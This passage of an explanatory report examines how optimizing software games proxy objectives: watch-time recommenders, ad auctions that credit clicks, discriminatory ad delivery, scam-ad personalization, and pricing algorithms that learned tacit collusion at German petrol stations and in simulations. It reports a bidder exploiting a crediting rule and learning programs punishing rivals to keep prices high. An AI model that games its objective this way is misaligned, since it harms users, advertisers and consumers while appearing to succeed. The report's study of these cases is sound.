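The correction did not cure objective gaming. If showing fewer ill-chosen long videos raises total viewing time, the old model was failing to maximise it. Correcting that prediction error did not change the objective, because step 4 converts the percentiles back into seconds before the app ranks anything. Suppose a user is likely to reach the 80th percentile on a short video, which means 20 seconds, and the 50th percentile on a long one, which means 40 seconds. The app still ranks the long video first. Ranking by percentile would reverse the order, but Kuaishou had no reason to do that because it judged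 its models by total viewing time. The test therefore provides no evidence that people liked their feeds more. Engineers are still working on the bias, for example in *DADF* (2026), another method for correcting predictions of viewing time.

### Satisfaction surveys and the 2019 demotion

YouTube said in a 2012 post that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The company later stopped relying on that signal alone. According to Goodrow's 2021 post, it began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given.

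Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was also planning a metric called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay staff and how to build its recommender. *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026), a summary by OutlierKit, which sells YouTube analytics, reports that by September 2026 YouTube was describing surveys as one signal alongside clicks, viewing time, likes, dislikes and comments.

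A star rating is probably a better proxy than viewing time, since it can distinguish a video that someone enjoyed from one they left playing. But people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and a viewer can give five stars to a video that persuades them of something false.

YouTube dealt with false and extreme material separately. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and less misinformation that could do harm, such as phony miracle cures for serious illness. It said these made up less than 1% of the videos on the site. Human evaluators rated sample videos, and software learned from their ratings to classify the rest. In December 2019 YouTube reported that people in the United States were spending 70% less time, on average, watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe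 to.

If the 70% figure is right, the recommender had been responsible for much of the viewing of borderline videos, at least in the sense that a different ranking could remove most of it. But YouTube gave only the percentage, not the hours viewed before or after, and outsiders could not check which videos it had classified as borderline. The figure also excludes viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites.

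### The dispute over extreme content

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known accusation in a 2018 *New York Times* essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began recommending white supremacist videos to her. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She suggested that the software had come to recommend increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching longer. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, denied in 2019 that extreme videos attract more engagement, and said that advertisers did not want to appear beside them.

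Tufekci's account makes four claims: the recommender offers increasingly extreme videos, people watch them, those people would not have found the videos otherwise, and the viewing-time objective is the reason. Researchers have tested the first three with different methods, and their results disagree less than one would expect from the headlines.

One method is to collect recommendations without a real user. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) studied 349 channels, sorted into mainstream media and three political groups of increasing extremity. From over 2 million recommendations, they found that a person could easily get from the mildest political group to the middle one. Videos in the most extreme group, the white nationalist "alt-right", were reachable only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. They also traced 72 million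 comments and found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on milder ones. This fits Tufekci's account, but it would also occur if people's views changed for other reasons and they went looking for new videos. The collected recommendations were not personalized, so they may differ from what a committed viewer saw.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) studied personalization by creating 100,000 automated accounts, giving each a viewing history with a political leaning and letting it follow recommendations. Accounts with right-leaning histories received more and more recommendations from extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels as they went on. Such channels never made up more than about 2.5% of recommendations,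 but over a third of the accounts encountered at least one. Because the automated accounts clicked as programmed, the audit measures what YouTube offers, not what people would choose.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the web histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube. They often arrived from other websites, and they read similar material elsewhere on the web. The researchers found no sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to the far right. This is the most useful study of the years before the 2019 demotion had taken full effect. However, its data came only from desktop computers and included the pages people opened but not the recommendations they saw and ignored.

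*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a browser extension that recorded both the recommendations 1,181 Americans saw in 2020 and what they clicked. Fewer than 2% of participants accounted for about four-fifths of the time spent on extremist channels. Those people mostly subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere, and had scored high on racial and gender resentment in earlier surveys. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such channels. But the study began more than a year after the demotion, so it can't establish what YouTube was recommending when Tufekci wrote.

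None of these methods shows what the same person would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied that question in 2024 using automated accounts they call counterfactual bots. The bots replayed a real user's history up to a certain point. One then continued with the videos the user actually watched, while others followed only recommendations. Viewing by the bots that followed recommendations was less partisan on average than viewing by the bot that followed the user's own choices, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users.

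The browsing studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommender turned large numbers of ordinary American viewers toward the far right. They can't rule out a serious effect on a small number of people, and they provide little evidence about teenagers, phone use or other countries. None of them tests whether the viewing-time objective was responsible, because only YouTube could have run the recommender with that objective removed and everything else unchanged. The Twitter audit had a chronological feed for comparison, but YouTube's recommendations have no such natural baseline. The extreme-content case therefore lacks the evidence of cause needed to count as a documented case of objective gaming. For the older case, involving clicks and thumbnails, that evidence is close to sufficient.

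### What regulators and courts have found

By late 2026, regulators and courts had gone furthest in pursuing a different accusation, that feeds built to maximize use harm people who can't stop watching. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and take effective measures to reduce those risks. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

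The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) objects to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. After examining TikTok's internal data, the Commission concluded that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

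On November 6 the Commission criticised the recommender itself, saying that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of the same TikTok recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok said the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate".

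As a safeguard, TikTok uses software that breaks up runs of similar videos when their theme is permitted but may do harm through repetition. The company's risk report rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removes. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the safeguard deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals can't show whether users still get several videos in a row on the same distressing theme.

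All of these European findings are preliminary. They are accusations based on an investigation, and TikTok can still answer them before any final decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November finding as the fifth against TikTok and notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

In 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to AP (2026), the jury concluded that Meta had built its platforms to hook young people and had not cared how this affected them. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies appealed in July.

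That verdict is stronger than a preliminary finding, though an appeals court could still reverse it. It concerns harm to one person from the design of whole platforms, and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by viewing time. If the jury was right, the design defeated the users' purposes but not Meta's, because it kept young people watching as Meta intended.

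## Advertising auctions that pay for likely clicks and sales

Feeds and video recommenders hold people's attention so that the platform can sell advertising, and other software decides which ad each person sees. Whenever Facebook has a space to fill, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

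$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser's bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking or buying. The quality score rates the ad's image and text. Advertisers generally set a budget and a goal, and Meta's software places the individual bids for them.

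Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a sale and a game company bids $3 for a click. If the software estimates that a user has a 0.5% chance of buying the shoes and a 5% chance of clicking on the game ad, showing the shoe ad is worth 10 cents and showing the game ad is worth 15 cents. The game ad wins if the two ads have equal quality scores.

This is a sensible way to sell space, since it keeps a rich advertiser from filling the feed with ads nobody wants. But the formula has no term for whether an ad changes what a person does, who ends up seeing it, or whether a click does that person any good.

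### Sales that would have happened anyway

An advertiser wants sales that it would not have made without the ad, but it usually pays for something easier to count. *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (Diemert, Meynet and colleagues, 2017) describes the industry standard as crediting a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked in the previous 30 days. The ad gets this credit whether or not it caused the sale.

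In a hypothetical example, person A has a 10% chance of buying whether or not the ad appears, while the ad raises person B's chance from 1% to 3%. A sale is worth $20 to the bidder, and both people click on the ad before buying.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 10% | 3% |
| Value of one showing, if credited sales count | $2.00 | $0.60 |
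| Value of one showing, if only caused sales count | $0.00 | $0.40 |

If a bidder showed an ad a thousand times to people like A, it would get credit for 100 sales, none of which the ad caused. With people like B, it would get credit for only 30 sales, but the ad would have caused 20 of them. A bidder that earns money on credited sales should therefore pay over three times as much to reach A as to reach B.

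The online marketplace eBay tested whether it was paying for ads to reach people who would have visited anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments on the ads eBay bought on search engines. The returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. Ads on brand keywords, which appear when someone searches for a company by name, had no measurable short-term benefit. This is plausible because a person who searches for "eBay" is probably going there already and can use the ordinary link. A lesser-known shop might get more from the same kind of ad.

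Facebook's advertisers have a similar measurement problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analyzed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment kept the ad from a random control group, so it could measure lift, the percentage by which the ad raised an outcome above what would have happened without it. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover the same answer by comparing people who had seen the ad with people who had not. They adjusted for differences between the two groups using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. These are the median lifts:

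| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose people who saw an ad made 1,050 purchases. A lift of 5% means the ad caused 50 of them. The better of the two statistical methods would attribute about 203 to the ad, and the other about 410. Crediting the ad with every purchase that followed it would give 1,050.

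So the people who saw the ads were already much more likely to buy, and Facebook's data could not fully account for the difference. The auction is one reason, since the estimated action rate helps decide who sees an ad. Heavy Facebook users also have more chances to see ads, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The statistical methods did worse on remarketing campaigns, which target people who have probably dealt with the advertiser before. These campaigns presumably reach many people like A.

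### What Criteo's bidder learned

The clearest example of an optimizer at work comes from Criteo, which buys advertising space for advertisers. Criteo trained its standard bidder on past clicks, which it labeled using the last-click rule. If someone clicked three times before buying, only the third click counted as a success.

Many of the successful clicks therefore came soon after an earlier click by the same person, so the bidding software bid far more for people who had just clicked on one of the advertiser's ads. Diemert and colleagues thought this was a poor time to spend the advertiser's money, because the person had already shown interest, another ad was unlikely to add much, and Criteo already stood to get the credit for any sale. The software learned from the labels to exploit the gap in the crediting rule, though nobody had told it to pursue these people.

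The replacement bidder estimated how much credit Criteo could still expect from the earlier click:

1. Let *t* be the time since the click. The probability that Criteo would still get the credit for a sale is about $e^{-\lambda t}$, because a rival's ad may win a later click.
2. Criteo's data gave a λ of about 6.25 × 10⁻⁶. If *t* is in seconds, that probability halves every 31 hours.
3. Another click can add only the credit that Criteo would otherwise lose, so the bidder multiplies its bid by $1-e^{-\lambda t}$.

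An hour after a click, the bid is about 2% of its usual level. It reaches half after 31 hours and 98% after a week.

Criteo tested a softer version of this rule on live traffic, splitting users between the old and new bidders. Criteo's short-term revenue fell, but its long-term measure, the value advertisers received minus the cost, rose by 5.5%. Advertisers got more sales for the same budget, and people saw fewer ads from a company right after clicking one of its ads.

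Waste fell when Criteo changed how its bidder valued a click, which is good evidence that the old valuation was a cause of the waste. The test had no control group without ads, so it couldn't measure how many sales either bidder caused.

A more thorough change is to bid only for how much an ad raises the chance of a sale. In *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015) compared a lift-based bidder of this kind with a conventional bidder and a passive one, which always bid zero to show how many people would act anyway. For one advertiser, the conventional bidder produced 11.2% more actions than the passive one, while the lift-based bidder produced 28.7% more than the passive one on the same budget. Yet according to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), the last-touch rule for crediting sales assigned more of them to the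 conventional bidder, even though the lift-based one had brought the advertiser more.

The outcome defeats the advertiser's intention, and the company placing the bids has only a weak reason to fix it. Moriwaki (2022), in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, writes that ad-buying platforms have been slow to adopt lift-based bidding partly because it is less profitable for them under the usual billing rules. Moriwaki's own system fits those rules and, in its tests, was the most profitable option for both platform and advertiser, so the conflict may not be permanent. Large platforms also offer advertisers free tools for running randomized experiments, which suggests they aren't trying to hide the problem. But *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) reports that most firms either don't or can't measure their ads experimentally, and an advertiser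 who sees only credited sales has no particular reason to complain.

### Job and housing ads that reach a skewed audience

The estimated action rate varies by person and can correlate with sex or race, even when the advertiser asks to reach everyone. Because each auction has one winner, a small difference in predictions can become a large difference in who sees the ad. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the software predicts that 1.1% of men and 0.9% of women will click on the job ad. If the best rival ad is always worth one cent per showing, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In practice, rival bids vary, so the split is less extreme.

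Prices can also skew who sees an ad. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran Facebook ads promoting science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ads consistently reached more men than women, although women outnumbered men on Facebook and were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that other advertisers were paying more to reach women, so ads with low bids lost more of those auctions.

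Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) described that test in *Discrimination through optimization* and checked the explanation by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, changing nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at high budgets.

To test whether an ad's content also mattered, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so that all faced the same competition. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, and one about cosmetics an audience over 90% female. The picture had the largest effect. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had noticeably changed how often they clicked.

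That suggested Facebook's software was choosing audiences based on the pictures themselves instead of people's reactions to them. For a stricter test, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that they looked like white squares to people but the files kept the image data. Among all American users, the audience was about 58% men for the "male" squares and about 44% men for the "female" ones, a difference that people's reactions could not explain because the squares looked the same to them.

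Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an ad reaches, so Ali and colleagues estimated it from location. Using North Carolina voter records, which list race, they uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook's breakdown by region then showed roughly how many people of each race had seen an ad. For the housing ads, they repeated each test with the regions reversed, in case the regions made a difference. They could not classify about a tenth of deliveries, which fell outside the chosen regions.

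They advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. Ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Housing ads showed little skew by sex, but the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%, depending on the property.

These results are strong evidence that the delivery system can produce the skew without the advertiser's help. They cover a small number of ads that the researchers had configured to maximize clicks, so they don't show how skewed the average job ad is.

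The software may well have predicted correctly that men would click more on lumber jobs. If so, it met its objective, and neither Facebook nor an advertiser who only wanted clicks had reason to complain. The outcome defeats the purpose of American anti-discrimination law, which restricts how housing and job opportunities reach people of different races and sexes. It also harms employers who wanted a broad pool of applicants and people who never learn that the job exists.

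### The housing settlement and its new metric

Before Ali and colleagues published their paper, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played a part.

The case went to the Justice Department, which filed a complaint and settled with Meta in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the housing law, and agreed to build a new delivery system for housing ads. It admitted none of the allegations. But when it launched the system, Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups, even without targeting by sex, age or zip code.

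The result was the Variance Reduction System, which compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the target audience saw in the previous 30 days. The delivered share is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The system tries to keep the gap small:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\right|$$

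If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 60% of an ad's showings go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the showings from women to men would remove it. While the ad runs, the software measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to bring each group's share of showings closer to its eligible share. Among ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81%.

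Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, found that Meta met its targets for May to August 2024. This finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because Guidehouse calculated the results from totals Meta supplied and had no access to the company's internal data.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical ads and labeling one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were actually for things like hair products, golf and education, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads. In all 18 comparisons, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Since the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat better, but is unlikely to explain such consistent drops.

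With the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups lost exposure. The system made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

The settlement's metric is itself a proxy, and Imana and colleagues found several ways to satisfy it without giving more people a chance at a home:

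- Repeated showings count. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero if the eligible shares are equal.
- Large and small ads count equally. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of showings. Meta could miss the race target on all of those and still comply.
- Nothing stops the total number of showings from falling.

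The second item is only a possibility, and the researchers did not find that Meta was applying the system selectively. They did show that another remedy, which splits an ad's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply, but the system reduced racial skew much less there. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% under the housing label, and 55–60% under the job and credit labels. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race and sex, not disability or national origin. Meta evidently had little commercial reason to correct the skew beyond what the government required.

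The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Meta still had special rules for housing, job and financial ads in September 2026, according to a copy of its help page kept by ConductAtlas (2026). Those rules don't show whether Meta still adjusts bids to the same targets now that the date has passed.

### Scam ads

A click on a fraudulent ad is a particularly bad sign of what someone wants. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents in which Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. According to the full text, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta also noted in the documents that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because its ad-personalization system tries to match their interests.

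When someone clicks on a fake investment offer, the auction formula's estimated action rate rises for similar ads shown to that person, so the people most easily taken in would see the most scams. The documents are good evidence that Meta's staff knew of this effect but weak evidence of its size, because Reuters gives no figure for how many more scams these people see and describes no experiment that turned personalization off.

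The scam ads came from fraudsters, not from the auction, and Meta's rules let many of the ads stay. The company banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. It charged suspects below that threshold more to win an auction, a policy it called "penalty bids". An advertiser with a 90% probability of fraud could therefore keep advertising at a higher price. The policy meant Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more on each one.

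This outcome goes against what users intend, and Meta had reasons both to fix it and to go slowly. The company projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. According to one document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to another, the legally riskiest scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In a February 2025 document, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million over half a year.

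Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. If so, Meta gave up some revenue to reduce fraud.

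A second Reuters report, in December 2025, suggests that the amount of scam advertising depended heavily on enforcement. Meta calculated that scams and other banned ads accounted for about 19% of its advertising revenue from China. A dedicated team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Meta made other changes during those months, including lifting a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, so the figures can't isolate the team's effect. They do show that Meta could remove much of the problem without redesigning its auction.

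## Pricing software that raised margins at German petrol stations

Other commercial software sets the price of the product itself, often by reacting to what competitors charge. In April 2011, two simple pricing rules drove the price of a biology book on Amazon to over $23 million.

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, published in 1992 and out of print. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts that a member of his lab looking to buy a copy found used ones from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller, profnath, was charging 99.83% of the other seller's price, and the other, bordeebook, was charging 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* gives bordeebook's multiplier as 1.270589.

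Each rule could make sense alone. A seller who slightly undercuts a rival comes first when buyers sort by price, and a seller with better customer ratings might hope to charge more than the rival. But 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268, so each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. Suppose bordeebook had started at $100:

| Round | Profnath's price (0.9983 × bordeebook's last price) | Bordeebook's price (1.270589 × profnath's new price) |
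|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 10 | $849 | $1,078 |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

At one round a day, the price would take under two months to climb from $100 to its April 18 peak of $23,698,655.93. Profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed it down to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Eisen had worked out the rules from the prices alone, but the $134.97 price matches his factor almost to the cent.

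People wrote both pricing rules, and neither program learned, experimented with prices or checked whether anyone was buying. The resulting price defeated the sellers' purpose, assuming they wanted to sell the book. A price of $23 million is also easy to notice, whereas software that profitably raised prices by a few cents could go unnoticed for years.

### Finding the software in the price data

More sophisticated pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), many of them adopted a product from a2i Systems. Vendors disclose little about how their programs work. According to their promotional material, the software trains on past prices, sales, costs and competitors' prices, then sets a price, observes the sales and uses the result to choose the next price, with the aim of maximizing profit. Vendors report that most customers let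 the software run without human intervention.

Germany is a good place to study the effects of pricing software because its petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since August 2013. The authorities introduced this rule partly because they worried about tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. Apps and car navigation systems use the data to direct drivers to cheap petrol, but the same data allows pricing software to detect a rival's price cut almost immediately.

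Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study the software's effect on margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so they had to infer it. Two of the researchers explain the method in a summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They looked for abrupt changes in four habits:

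- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how fast it reacted to competitors' price changes;
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it reacted to local weather.

For each station and pricing habit, the researchers tested every week as a possible turning point and picked the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if the turning points for at least two habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the software as widely available.

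The number of stations counted as adopters depends on which pricing habits are used to identify them. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three habits, one of which they later dropped, and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The main pattern in the results was the same in both versions, which suggests that it does not depend on the exact criteria.

A second problem is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. A sharp manager might buy it and also raise the station's earnings in other ways. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, a predictor economists call an instrument. Brand headquarters had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, so a station whose brand supported the software was more likely to get it whatever its own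 circumstances.

The method fails if headquarters also raised margins in another way at the same time, such as by ordering its stations to charge more. The researchers also used local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, because the software runs over the internet, and the draft reports similar, somewhat larger effects. A brand's pricing policy has no obvious connection to local broadband, so this check makes a change by headquarters a less likely explanation.

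### Higher margins where every competitor adopted

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but the average hides large differences between local markets. The table shows the pattern that Assad and colleagues report in the published study, with the size of the increase taken from Clark and Ershov's summary:

| Stations in the local market | Which of them adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
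| One | That station | No increase |
| Two or three | Only some | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Increase of almost 40% |

The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition, since margins rose only where competing stations both used it. The draft found no significant change in the average margin of a station with no competitors, and such a station's highest prices even fell. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand or wholesale costs better, these stations should have benefited too. Margins also didn't change in a duopoly (two competing stations) with one adopter.

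The size of the margin increase is less certain than the pattern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites an increase of 28% in duopolies, a figure from an early version of the study. The 2021 draft has 38%, and MSI (2024) gave 30% for markets of two or three stations when announcing a talk by Ershov. In the 2021 draft, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, in duopolies where both stations adopted the software.

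According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Around the same time, each station became more likely to cut its price immediately after the other did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the rival always follows.

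The delay before margins rose is some of the best evidence that the software learned, because a fixed price-matching rule would have worked from the first day. The evidence isn't conclusive, since station owners could also have spent a year adjusting the settings. The draft's data ends in December 2018, so it covers only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted the software in mid-2017.

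### How simulated programs learned to keep prices high

The researchers could not inspect the petrol stations' software, so the proposed explanation comes from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simple learning programs in charge of competing firms. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market, and each was set to maximize only its own long-run profit.

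They used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates how good each possible price is in each situation. The situation *s* is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* and earning profit π, the program updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

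The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the term in square brackets, which is the profit earned now plus the value of the best price in the next situation, *s′*. The learning rate α sets how fast the program revises its estimates, and δ (0.95) sets how much future profit counts. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate.

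The researchers measured average profit on a scale from ordinary competition (0%) to what a monopolist would earn (100%). The programs' profits reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Economists call high prices collusive only when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them by making undercutting unprofitable. To test for this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period and watched how the other reacted.

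In one common case, both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, compared with a cost of 1 and a competitive price of about 1.47. After one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The program that had cut its price lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average, and over 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

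The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and they made only slightly more than competitive profits. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. These results are good evidence that punishment kept the simulated prices high and that the programs learned it by trial and error. The punishment also resembles the German pattern, where stations matched price cuts quickly but did not match increases.

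### Objections about speed and set-up

Calvano and colleagues' programs typically took about 850,000 periods to settle. If prices change once an hour, as they do on average in the German study, that is 97 years. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to firms. It adds that competitors in the simulations must all use the same program with the same settings and starting time, although a firm could do better with another pricing rule. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement, which is already illegal, to coordinate these choices.

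Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Profits in their simulations began to rise long before the programs settled, and a firm can train its software before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired each trained program with a new opponent. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time. Even a tenth of 97 years is far longer than the German delay, however. (Programs that trade in financial markets could get through that many periods in days, and researchers have simulated collusion among them too.)

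In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a faster learning method, in which programs revise their estimates for many similar prices at once. The programs could reach collusion in about 50,000 periods, or six years if prices change hourly. The results were less reliable, with an average profit gain of about 30%, and the rival's response made a price cut unprofitable in only 36% of tests.

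Six years is still too long. After 10,000 periods, or just over a year of hourly prices, the prices in Frick's simulations were still close to competitive. Another method Frick tried achieved a profit gain of over 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months, but those programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. Drivers would pay just as much, but a competitor could easily exploit such a program by undercutting it. The quick matching of price cuts in Germany doesn't fit that behavior.

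The simulations show that programs can learn to collude but do not reproduce the timing seen in Germany. The commercial software may have learned faster because it started with historical data or because one vendor's program learned from many stations, but nobody outside the companies knows.

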